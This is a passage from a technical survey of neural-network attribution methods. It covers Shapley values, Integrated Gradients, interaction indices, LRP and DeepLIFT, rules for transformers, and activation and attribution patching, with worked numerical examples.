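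For the example unit, Integrated Gradients attributes 4/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. The independent effect of x1 accounts for 1 of its 4/3, so the interaction contributes 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. Although x2 has the smaller weight, it receives the larger share of the interaction because it has no effect without x1, so its entire attribution comes from the interaction.

### Functional ANOVA

Statisticians have long used a similar decomposition, functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). It represents a function as the sum of a constant, a function of each feature, a function of each pair of features, and so on. The component for a set S is the average score with the features in S held fixed, minus the components of all smaller subsets of S.

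*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that the functional ANOVA components at a given input equal the dividends of the corresponding value function. A fixed baseline, an interventional average and a conditional average each give a different ANOVA. With the fixed baseline, the components are also the Taylor groups, if the Taylor series exists.

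The size of an interaction therefore depends on the reference. With the baseline (0, 0), the interaction in the example unit's score at (1, 1) is 1. If the reference is instead a distribution in which the four corners of the unit square are equally likely, the score of 2 splits into a constant of 3/4, individual effects of 3/4 and 1/4, and an interaction of 1/4. Because the features are independent under this distribution, the variances of the components add up to the variance of the score, 9/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 11/16. The interaction accounts for one eleventh of that variance.

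With conditional averages, correlation alone can produce interactions. In the earlier example with f = x1 and two features that are always equal, the dividends at (1, 1) are 1/2 for each feature and −1/2 for the pair. The interaction is negative because the two features carry the same information, even though the network does not combine them.

### Fourteen methods as allocation rules

Deng and colleagues use the Taylor terms to compare fourteen attribution methods. They argue that each method gives a feature some fraction of every independent effect and every interaction, and that the methods differ only in these fractions.

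At a fraction t of the way from the baseline to the input, a term of total degree n = κ_1 + … + κ_d equals tⁿ·I(κ). Its derivative with respect to feature i, times the feature's total change, is κ_i·t^(n−1)·I(κ). Averaging this over the path gives the rule for Integrated Gradients, (κ_i/n)·I(κ). Setting t = 1 instead gives the rule for gradient × input with a zero baseline, κ_i·I(κ).

| Method | What feature i receives from a term that contains it | x1²·x2 at (1, 1) |
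|---|---|---|
| Adding one feature to the baseline | The whole term if no other feature is in it, otherwise nothing | (0, 0) |
| Shapley value | An equal share | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Integrated Gradients | A share proportional to its exponent | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Occlusion | The whole term | (1, 1) |
| Gradient × input | The whole term times its exponent | (2, 1) |

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a fair allocation. A method should account for almost all of the Taylor terms, give no part of a term to features outside it, and divide each term into shares that add up to the whole term.

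By their assessment, gradient × input, Grad-CAM and the layer-wise rule LRP-ε break the principle of accounting for almost all terms, because they use only first-order terms. Deep Taylor and LRP-αβ, which are also layer-wise rules, credit features for interactions they take no part in. Occlusion breaks the principle of adding up, because it gives the full value of a three-feature interaction to each of the three features. Prediction Difference, which averages occlusion over several replacement values, breaks it too. Removing a whole image patch and giving every pixel in it the total drop breaks the principle of adding up and also credits pixels for interactions they take no part in. The remaining six methods satisfy all three principles: Integrated Gradients, expected gradients, Shapley values, Deep SHAP and two versions of DeepLIFT.

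The assessment of gradient × input relies on a theorem that wrongly equates the method's attributions with the first-order terms of the expansion. Those terms use derivatives at the baseline, whereas gradient × input uses derivatives at the input. For x1·x2, the first-order terms at (0, 0) are zero, yet gradient × input gives (1, 1). As the table shows, the method overcounts the higher-order terms instead of ignoring them, so it violates the principle about adding up. Deng and colleagues' numerical checks could easily have missed this error because they used noisy copies of the input as baselines, where the two derivatives may be close.

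The principles also give no reason to prefer Shapley values to Integrated Gradients, or the reverse. Deng and colleagues suggest that Shapley values may suit images better, because Integrated Gradients tends to favour pixels with large values, such as white ones. Their theorem does not imply this, since Integrated Gradients divides each term according to its exponents, not the values of the features. At (10, 1), for example, it divides the product x1·x2 equally, giving 5 to each feature. A method that breaks a principle may still be right for another purpose. Occlusion overcounts interactions, but it correctly measures the effect of removing one feature.

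In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) reach a similar framework for continuous features. They characterise each method by how it distributes interactions, and each gradient-based method by how it treats products of powers. Different combinations of criteria single out different methods.

### What single-feature scores lose

A function of d features has 2^d − 1 dividends besides the constant, while an attribution has only d numbers, so some different functions must have the same attribution. At (1, 1), Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both assign (1/2, 1/2) to x1·x2 and to (x1 + x2)/2, although removing x1 lowers the product by 1 and the average by only 1/2. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) points out that one cannot tell from Shapley values whether a model adds up individual effects or combines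 features in complex ways. A feature can also receive zero while taking part in several interactions. For x1·x2 − x1·x3 at (1, 1, 1), the Shapley value of x1 is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0.

Interactions between words are common in language. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Single-feature methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which hides that the positive meaning comes from the pair. Fumagalli and colleagues studied a sentiment model on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On its own, "but" lowered the score, yet its Shapley value was positive because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

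Interaction indices extend attributions to groups of features. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n features. With n = 1 they are the ordinary Shapley values, and with n = d they are the dividends.

Bordt and von Luxburg relate these values to generalized additive models, which are sums of functions that each depend on only a few features. If no function in the sum depends on more than n features, the n-Shapley values with the interventional value function recover the components exactly. The Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap indices give the same result. With the conditional value function, exact recovery also requires the features to be independent.

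If the model contains larger interactions than the index allows, the index must divide their effect among smaller sets of features, and the choice of rule matters again. For x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), 2-Shapley values give 1/2 to each pair and −1/6 to each single feature, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives 1/3 to each pair and nothing to single features. Both add up to 1. The negative values come only from the rule for dividing the effect, since no feature lowers the model's output here.

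### The cost of finding interactions

Computing one dividend for a set of s features takes 2^s evaluations of v, and computing all of them takes 2^d. Even with a limit of five features per set, 100 features form about 79 million nonempty sets.

Errors in v also accumulate. If each value of v has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in a dividend for ten features has standard deviation 32σ, because the dividend adds and subtracts 1,024 values. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, whose only component is one interaction. Using up to a million samples to estimate v, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction, but would have needed far more samples to measure it precisely.

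Kang and colleagues therefore search for interactions in a different form, the Fourier transform of the value function:

v(S) = Σ_T (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T).

Each term changes sign according to whether S contains an even or odd number of the features in T. A coefficient F(T) is a signed average of all 2^d values, so it does not amplify noise as dividends do. SPEX also avoids computing every coefficient. It chooses masks, the patterns of removed words, that reveal only the sums of groups of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most groups contain at most one large one. SPEX then shifts the masks, which flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern, and identifies its features from the pattern using a code designed to correct errors in digital messages.

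SPEX can handle about 1,000 features, but with 100 features it still needs around 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs about tenfold. When a language model has a large Fourier coefficient for a group of features, it usually also has large ones for the groups formed by removing one of those features. In two tasks, more than 80% of these smaller groups had coefficients among the largest. Decision trees capture such patterns easily, so ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs and computes the coefficients from the trees.

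For images, *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) finds pairs of pixels with a large mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j, and merges them into larger sets. The method requires a smooth substitute for the ReLU, because with the ReLU itself, second derivatives would miss interactions such as the one in the example unit.

Some explanations are hard to compute even when all the interactions are known. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies networks built as sums of functions of small groups of features. A sufficient explanation is a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the others take. Finding the smallest such set is hard for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to contain harder problems than NP, even when no group exceeds a fixed size. But if the overlapping groups merge into small separate clusters, the problem needs only a linear number of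 rounds of verification queries.

### Do trained networks use few interactions?

All of these shortcuts work best if most interactions are negligible. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) provide the broadest evidence that they are, in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They tested image classifiers, a classifier of 3D shapes, and language models with up to about 14 billion parameters. For each input, they chose nine or ten features and computed the score for every combination. They fitted these scores with AND terms, which count when all features in a set are present, and OR terms, which count when at least one is.

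Ten features give about 2,000 possible terms, but on average only 10 to 79 of them, depending on the model, had a noticeable effect. The 100 largest terms reproduced the scores with an R² of 0.997, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The fitting procedure favours sparse solutions because it minimises the total size of the terms, and it has about twice as many terms as scores to match. But no procedure could fit 1,024 random scores this closely with 100 terms, so the result does reflect some regularity in the networks.

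It is less clear how far this extends to whole inputs. For images, Zhang and colleagues used the ten regions with the strongest activations and left the rest of the image in place. For text, they selected meaningful words and phrases by hand. A network with few interactions among these features could still have many among the others.

Butler and colleagues tested longer inputs and found that, for film reviews of 256 to 512 words, about 200 Fourier coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of their full fitted model. On four datasets, their method predicted the outputs for masked inputs about 15–25% better than a fit that used only single features, which stopped improving as the number of samples grew. However, the masks removed about half the features at random, so the fits describe how the networks respond to heavily damaged inputs. The networks may combine words differently in intact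 text.

There are also attempts to prove that sparsity must arise. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) argues that well-trained networks usually have few significant dividends. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) lists the three conditions behind the proof:

- The network has no interactions above some order M.
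- The average score never falls as more features become present.
- The average score with few features present is not too small compared with the average with more, which excludes networks that respond only when nearly everything is there.

*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) applies the same conditions to language models and reports that a small set of strong interactions dominates their predictions. But the condition on M assumes part of what we want to explain. Zhang and colleagues instead require the average score to change smoothly with the number of features present. An average does not reveal interactions that cancel, though. For example, the function x1·x2 − x3·x4 has two interactions but averages zero for every number of features present. The bound on the number of interactions therefore includes a factor for cancellation, which they measure in trained networks but do not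 derive, so the argument explains sparsity only where cancellation is limited.

Interactions also change during training. In an image classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained for 256 epochs, interactions among many features first weakened, then grew again as the network began to overfit. More than 70% of its single-feature effects also appeared in a second network trained on different images, but only about a third of its six-feature interactions did. A short list of interactions may therefore be a poor description of a network that has memorised much of its training data.

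Whether a function is sparse also depends on the terms used to describe it. A score that is 1 when an even number of ten features are present and −1 otherwise is a single Fourier term. The same score has 1,023 nonzero dividends besides the constant, some hundreds of times larger than the score itself. The product of ten features has only one nonzero dividend but 1,024 Fourier terms. Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR terms are only one way to describe what a network computes.

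A model with many interactions can still be easy to understand. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high degrees of interaction in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by finding the most similar training examples. Showing those examples explains a prediction completely, even though listing the interactions would be impractical.

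## Layer-wise rules that replace the derivative

Shapley values and interaction indices treat the network as a single function, so they need many evaluations of it. Layer-wise rules use the values the network computes on the way to its output. They start with the score, divide it among the units of the last hidden layer, divide each unit's share among the units below it, and continue down to the features. This takes one backward pass, about as much computation as a gradient.

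### The ε-rule and the Rescale rule

Sebastian Bach and others introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. In LRP, a unit's share of the score is its relevance, R. Suppose that unit j forms the weighted sum z_j = Σ_i w_ij·a_i + b_j and outputs a_j = σ(z_j), where a_i is the output of unit i in the layer below. Unit i supplies the part w_ij·a_i of z_j, so it receives the same fraction of unit j's relevance:

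R_i = Σ_j [w_ij·a_i/(z_j + ε·sign(z_j))] · R_j.

This is the ε-rule, in which the small positive number ε prevents division by zero. The bias contributes b_j to the sum and keeps the corresponding share of the relevance. With these shares included, the total relevance is the same in every layer, apart from a small amount that ε absorbs.

DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar and others published in 2017, divides the change in the score from a baseline x′. It runs the network on both the input and the baseline to obtain each unit's values z_j and a_j at the input and z′_j and a′_j at the baseline. The backward pass starts with f(x) − f(x′) and follows the Rescale rule:

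R_i = Σ_j [w_ij·(a_i − a′_i)/(z_j − z′_j)] · R_j.

The bias cancels in z_j − z′_j, so the fractions for each unit sum to 1. DeepLIFT therefore satisfies completeness if the network consists only of weighted sums and single-input activation functions.

### The modified chain rule

Ancona and colleagues show that both rules are the chain rule with a different factor for each nonlinearity. Suppose that every unit's relevance in some layer equals its output times a multiplier, R_j = a_j·m_j. This is true at the output, where the relevance is the score and the multiplier is 1. With ε close to 0, the ε-rule gives

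R_i = Σ_j (w_ij·a_i/z_j)·σ(z_j)·m_j = a_i · Σ_j w_ij·[σ(z_j)/z_j]·m_j.

The relevance in the layer below is therefore an output times a multiplier, and the same step works for every layer down to the features. Backpropagation uses the same formula for the multipliers, but with the slope σ′(z_j) instead of the ratio σ(z_j)/z_j. The same argument applies to DeepLIFT, with the difference quotient (σ(z_j) − σ(z′_j))/(z_j − z′_j) in place of the slope, and each feature's attribution is its final multiplier times x_i − x′_i.

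For a ReLU, this ratio equals the slope, which is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. LRP with ε near 0 therefore equals gradient × input in a ReLU network. The relevance assigned to the biases equals the constant c(x) of the local affine map. A larger ε reduces the contribution of units with small z.

For other activation functions, the ratio can differ greatly from the slope. At z = 0.01, the sigmoid has a slope of 0.25 but a ratio of about 50, because its output is near 1/2 when its input is near 0. Ancona and colleagues found that the ε-rule did not give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus units. For functions with σ(0) = 0, such as tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, so it stays moderate. If the network also has no biases, LRP and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline are identical.

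For the example unit at (1, 1), LRP gives the gradient × input values, 2 and 1, and assigns −1 to the bias. DeepLIFT uses the changes between the baseline and the input, where z rises from −1 to 2 and the output rises from 0 to 2. The difference quotient is 2/3, so the attributions are 2·2/3 = 4/3 and 1·2/3 = 2/3.

Integrated Gradients gives the same values because z moves between −1 and 2 at a constant rate along the straight path, so the average slope of the ReLU along the path equals the difference quotient. In a deeper network, the two methods can differ because z may not change at a constant rate, and the average of a product of slopes generally differs from the product of their averages. Ancona and colleagues still found that DeepLIFT was usually a good approximation to Integrated Gradients in networks without multiplications.

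### What goes wrong with multiplication

Ancona and colleagues give ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2) as an example where DeepLIFT loses completeness. The score is 1 at (2, 1), where both factors equal 1, and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). The difference quotient is 1/2 for the first ReLU, whose z rises from −1 to 1, and 1 for the second. The version of DeepLIFT they analyse keeps the ordinary derivative for operations with several inputs. The derivative of a product with respect to one factor is the other factor, which is 1 here. The attributions are therefore 2·1/2·1 = 1 for x1 and 1·1·1 = 1 for x2. They sum to 2, twice the change in the score.

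Integrated Gradients gives 3/4 and 1/4, which sum to 1. Using the derivatives of a product assigns its full value to each factor, so a layer-wise method needs a separate rule for multiplication, which gated networks use in every layer. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT performed poorly in a recurrent network with such gates and that its results differed from those of Integrated Gradients.

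### The function or one way of computing it

A layer-wise rule uses intermediate values, and two networks can compute the same function through different ones. Consider

A(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x2) − 1) and

B(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)).

If x1 is at least 1, the outer ReLUs receive the same input. If x1 is below 1, neither receives a positive input, so both networks output 0. At (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the score is 1 and the attributions are:

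| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | (3/2, −1/2) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients | (3/2, −1/2) | (3/2, −1/2) |
| LRP with ε near 0 | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance here because it compares only the baseline and the input. In B, the outer ReLU receives 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so its difference quotient is 1. Along the straight path between them, however, the value it receives first falls below zero, and the unit is off for half the path. The ε-rule gives the same result for both networks because it equals gradient × input, which depends only on the local function.

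This protection disappears when a network multiplies signals. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines a rule that divides a product's relevance equally between its two factors. For x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4), the score is 24. If the network computes (x1·x2)·x3, the rule gives 12 to x3 and 6 to each of the others. If it computes x1·(x2·x3), the rule gives 12 to x1 and 6 to each of the others. In both cases, removing any one feature lowers the score by 24.

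You et al. also tested this on images of handwritten digits. Their network's attention has no softmax, so its matrix multiplications can be done in either order without changing the output. The two orders gave attributions with a correlation of only 0.79, although the weights were the same. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the multiplications, which prevents this reordering.

One defence of layer-wise rules is that someone may want to explain the computation itself. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi et al., 2024) describes LRP as following the network's activations in reverse, and LRP gives a relevance to every hidden unit. For example, LRP distinguishes Armenta's two networks for 3x by the relevances of their hidden units, which no attribution to the input alone could do.

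The defence works only for differences that are part of the mechanism we want to understand. Programmers may choose an order of multiplication for speed, or merge a batch normalisation layer with the layer before it, and neither choice changes what the network has learned. You et al. describe a partial remedy, which is to merge batch normalisation layers this way in every network before applying LRP.

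### The root point in deep Taylor decomposition

The ε-rule divides relevance in proportion to each part of a weighted sum, but other divisions also preserve the total. Deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to derive the right one. It starts from a root point x̃, where the function is zero. If x̃ lies in the same linear region as x, or on its boundary, then

f(x) = ∇f(x)·(x − x̃),

and the terms of this sum are the attributions. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) calls the root point the one free variable of a Taylor decomposition, and suggests that a good root for an image removes the object but leaves the rest alone. The deep version applies the decomposition to each layer in turn, which avoids a search for a root of the whole network.

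For one ReLU unit, the usual way to find a root is to move from x in some direction v until the weighted sum reaches zero. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, show how the choice of v leads to the different LRP rules. Feature i receives the fraction w_i·v_i/(w·v) of the unit's relevance. For the example unit at (1, 1), four directions give:

| Direction v | Root point | Attributions |
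|---|---|---|
| The weights, (2, 1) | (0.2, 0.6) | (1.6, 0.4) |
| The features with positive weights, (1, 1) | (1/3, 1/3) | (4/3, 2/3) |
| x1 only | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| x2 only | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |

For any number r, the attributions can be r and 2 − r, because (1 − r/2, r − 1) is always a root. The baseline (0, 0) is not a valid root even though the score there is 0, because it lies inside the region where the unit is off and the gradient is zero.

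The theory doesn't constrain the attributions any better when the network has several layers. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if small changes in a layer's input leave its root points unchanged, the whole procedure reduces to a form of gradient × (input − root). If the root points change, their derivatives enter the attributions, and because the theory puts no limit on these derivatives, it can justify any attribution.

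They also computed the root points that four common rules imply in a small random network with three layers. For every rule, some of these points lay in a different linear region from the input, where the Taylor formula no longer applies. This one untrained network disproves any guarantee that the root points stay in the input's region, but it does not show how often they leave it in trained networks. The rules may still be useful, but deep Taylor decomposition is not a reason to trust them.

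### Why some rules ignore the later layers

The second row of the table is the z⁺-rule, which deep Taylor decomposition recommends for layers whose inputs come from ReLUs. It divides relevance in proportion to the positive contributions only:

R_i = Σ_j [max(0, w_ij·a_i)/Σ_k max(0, w_kj·a_k)] · R_j.

Deng and colleagues note that any such layer-wise method multiplies the output by one matrix per layer. Under the z⁺-rule, these matrices have no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) prove in *When Explanations Lie* that, under mild conditions, the product of many non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. Multiplying any vector by such a matrix gives the same heat map up to a scale factor, and normalising the map for display removes that factor.

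Suppose, for example, that every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% to the first and 60% to the second. If all the relevance starts at the first unit, the split after one layer is (0.7, 0.3). If it starts at the second, the split is (0.4, 0.6). After five layers, the two splits are (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). Each layer averages the relevance with positive weights, which reduces the difference between the two splits to 30% of its previous size, so the choice of starting unit soon has almost no effect.

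The theorem assumes that the matrices converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Convolutions with 1 × 1 filters violate the last condition because they do not mix positions in the image, so convergence happens separately at each position. To test actual networks, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured how well the results aligned. On the image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified backpropagation rules they tested reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. For one picture of a cat and a dog, the z⁺-rule gave almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

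DeepLIFT and the ε-rule with ε near 0 did not converge. The ε-rule keeps the signs of the contributions, so differences between output units need not average out. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each affect the other through negative weights. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged too.

A common compromise is to apply the ε-rule to the final dense layers and the z⁺-rule to the convolutions. On VGG-16 this makes the maps depend on the class, but only by brightening or dimming whole areas of a fixed pattern. Weighting negative contributions more heavily can slow the convergence, but it makes the maps noisier.

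Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. It follows the ordinary backward pass but also sets every negative gradient to zero at each ReLU. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, show that the result can be approximately a copy of the image. Take a network with random weights and one convolutional layer, and let y be a small patch of the image. For this patch, guided backpropagation computes

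Σ_i max(0, V_i)·w_i, summed over the filters with w_i·y > 0,

where w_i is a filter and V_i is its weight in the class score. The filters in the sum all lean towards y, but in other directions they are equally likely to point either way. With many filters, the other directions cancel and the sum points along y, so the map reproduces the patch up to its overall intensity. This happens for every class, because max(0, V_i) has the same positive average for all of them. Without the extra rule, V_i averages to zero and the map is noise.

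Small filters make the image easy to recover. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, a convolutional network with 64 filters recovered it better than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. In a trained VGG-16, the recovery is partial because the filters block some patches, such as those without edges. Nie and colleagues also altered a picture of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, but the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The saliency map changed considerably, but the guided map hardly changed.

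*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes reading such maps as showing the input information the network used, rather than as scores for the inputs. Under this reading, the maps may still help identify what passes through the early layers, but a map that is the same for every class cannot explain why one class scored higher than another.

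### Rules for transformers

Gradient × input does badly in transformers partly because, as the scaling argument showed, its attributions cancel in normalisation and count products twice. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length turns the first entry into 0.6. For this output, gradient × input attributes 0.384 to the first entry and −0.384 to the second, which sum to 0. Treating the length as a constant 5 instead gives the first entry the full 0.6.

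The softmax in attention adds another difficulty. When a token has an attention weight of 0.99, the derivative of that weight with respect to the token's attention score is 0.99·0.01, or about 0.01. The gradient therefore assigns almost no credit to the score, even if a large change to it would redirect the attention. Achtibat and colleagues also blame shattered gradients for noisy attributions, which they see in vision transformers but not in language models.

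Early work changed only some of these operations. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a 2022 method by Ali and others that treats the attention weights and the normalisation statistics as constants, so relevance flows only through the value vectors that attention averages. As with the detached Jacobian, a token gets no credit for directing attention to other tokens. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the first implementations also applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the blocks between them.

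AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights as well. Its main rules are:

- An activation function with one input passes its relevance on unchanged. In terms of the modified chain rule, this is the ratio σ(z)/z. For Swish, the ratio is just the smooth factor between 0 and 1, so it can't become very large as it does for the sigmoid.
- A product gives half its relevance to each factor. This rule applies to the multiplication of attention weights by values and of queries by keys, the vectors whose products are the attention scores.
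- A softmax with inputs z_i and outputs s_i gives input i the relevance z_i·(R_i − s_i·Σ_j R_j), where R_j is the relevance of output j.

In a SwiGLU gate, the first two rules send half the relevance through the Swish factor and half through the linear factor. Golden's detached Jacobian sends all of it through the linear factor. The equal split matches the Shapley values of a two-factor product when an absent factor is set to zero, but this holds only for each multiplication separately, not for the whole network.

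The softmax rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion at the current input. The derivative of s_j with respect to z_i is s_j·(1 − s_i) if i = j and −s_j·s_i otherwise. Multiplying by z_i·R_j/s_j and summing over j gives the rule. The rule does not preserve total relevance, because a softmax with N inputs outputs 1/N for each even when all inputs are zero. Achtibat and colleagues assign this default output to a hidden bias, which receives the missing relevance.

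The hidden bias can absorb a large share of the relevance. If there is only one token to attend to, its attention weight is always 1, whatever the softmax input z is. The product rule still gives half the relevance to that weight. If R is that half, the softmax rule then gives z a relevance of z·(R − 1·R) = 0. Half the relevance therefore ends up in the hidden bias, even though the attention weight could not have been different.

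You et al. argue that the linear approximation also fails when several attention scores are large but similar, since removing one token can then have a much greater effect than one would estimate from the slopes. They found that treating attention weights as constants brought the attributions closer to the effects of removing tokens, mainly in the middle and later layers, though the gain was large on only one of two text datasets. They tested BERT, an older and smaller language model, and removed tokens by masking them, which can produce unnatural inputs.

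For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues reduce noise with the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. As γ grows, this rule approaches the z⁺-rule, so using a large γ to reduce noise risks losing information about the later layers, as the z⁺-rule does.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier methods gave no relevance to a token's position. Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding. If the token contributes 0.3 to an entry of the sum and its position contributes 0.1, the position should receive a quarter of the relevance, which is lost if a method reports only the token's share. Models such as Llama instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and Bakish and colleagues assign relevance to these rotations in every layer. Their rules preserve the total relevance, but their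 final score for each token adds up only the positive entries, so the published maps no longer sum to the model's score.

All these rules can run as a modified backward pass. For example, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP for a transformer as the input times a gradient with altered local derivatives. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to the individual operations that automatic-differentiation software records, so one implementation can handle many architectures. The attributions then depend on the recorded operations, so two programs that multiply the same three numbers in a different order can produce different attributions.

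## Attribution to components inside the network

The layer-wise rules assign a relevance to every hidden unit before reaching the input. Other methods can also be applied to hidden units if we treat their activations as features. Let a be the activation of a component, such as a neuron or an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer). The network's output score is then g(a, x), where g includes everything the network computes from a and the paths from the input x that bypass a. Because a is an input to g, most methods for input features have counterparts for components. Zhang and colleagues list several, including Shapley values for neurons and a linear fit in the style of LIME.

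### Activation patching

The counterpart of occlusion is activation patching. It runs the network on two inputs, replaces a in the first run with its value a′ from the second, and recomputes everything that depends on it:

patch_a = g(a, x) − g(a′, x).

A component's patching effect is given by the occlusion formula, with a baseline taken from a run on another input. The two inputs usually differ in one respect. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses pairs such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", and scores how strongly the model prefers verbs like "are" to verbs like "is". A component with a large patching effect on this score carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

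A component whose activation is the same in both runs gets an attribution of zero, whatever it does. For example, a head that detects that a verb must come next would have no effect in this comparison. Setting activations to zero instead would include such components, but zero may be outside the range the network normally produces, and it can then disrupt the output even when the component is unimportant. A patched value a′ comes from a real run, although it may never occur together with the other activations of the first run.

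The result also depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose that x1 and x2 in the example unit are the activations of two components, with values (1, 1) in the first run and (0, 0) in the second. Patching each second-run value into the first run lowers the score by its occlusion value, 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. Patching each first-run value into the second run raises the score by only 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. So x2 is necessary for the full score, even though restoring it alone does not raise the score.

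Unlike input features, components can depend on each other. If component a affects the score only through component b, and b depends only on a, then patching either one produces the whole change in the score. Adding up the effects of components in different layers therefore counts the same change more than once, even in a linear network.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for this purpose in 2022, estimates all the effects at once with a first-order Taylor expansion:

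patch_a ≈ (a − a′) · ∂g/∂a.

The formula is gradient × (input − baseline), applied to activations. If the activation a is a vector, the product is a dot product. Two forward passes compute the activations, and one backward pass computes the gradients for every component.

It has the same weakness. Suppose the score depends on an activation a through ReLU(2a − 1), with a = 1 in the first run and a = 0 in the second. The score is 1 in the first run and 0 in the second, so the true effect is 1. The slope at a = 1 is 2, which gives an estimate of 2·1 = 2. The slope at a = 0 is 0, which gives an estimate of 0. Averaging the slope between a = 0 and a = 1 gives the correct estimate of 1, because the slope is 0 over the first half and 2 over the second. This averaging always gives the correct effect for a single activation, as it does for a single input feature.

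### Sources of error in transformers

In a transformer, the worst errors of this kind occur in the softmax that computes attention weights. Suppose there are two tokens to attend to, and a patch changes the difference between their attention scores from 5 to −5. The first token's weight falls by 0.987, but the gradient at the starting point, where the softmax is nearly flat, predicts a fall of only 0.066. Kramár and colleagues found many such underestimates among queries and keys. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only for the later steps. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

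A second error arises when a component affects the output along several paths whose effects nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the effect through later layers is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, as −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues' method, GradDrop, therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In one test on the model Pythia-12B, GradDrop corrected particularly large underestimates for three neurons. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third had no direct effect.

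Normalisation can make a gradient-based estimate of a patch's effect inaccurate when the patch replaces a large part of a token's vector. For example, let the score be the first entry of a vector after division by its length. Replacing (3, 4) with (−4, 3) changes the score from 0.6 to −0.8, a drop of 1.4. The gradient at (3, 4) is (0.128, −0.096), which gives an estimated drop of only 0.8. Holding the divisor constant at 5 gives the exact drop of 1.4, because both vectors have length 5. Nanda recommended fixing the divisor because activations from two runs often have similar lengths but different directions.

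Later components can also compensate for a patch by changing their own outputs, which makes the true patching effect small. This is a limitation of activation patching itself, not of the gradient estimate. Measuring only the direct effect, which bypasses later components, would give zero to any component that works entirely through others. In a language model, that includes everything at token positions before the last.

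AtP\*, which combines the attention correction with GradDrop, is meant to produce a shortlist of components to patch. Kramár and colleagues patched components in order of their estimated effects and counted how many forward passes it took to find those with the largest true effects. On Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching needed fewer forward passes than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components. The attention correction usually improved it further, but GradDrop's extra computation was not always worthwhile. Missed components hurt the score in this test much more than false alarms, because the patching step catches false alarms. The test does not measure how close the estimated effects are to the true ones.

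### Integrated gradients on activations

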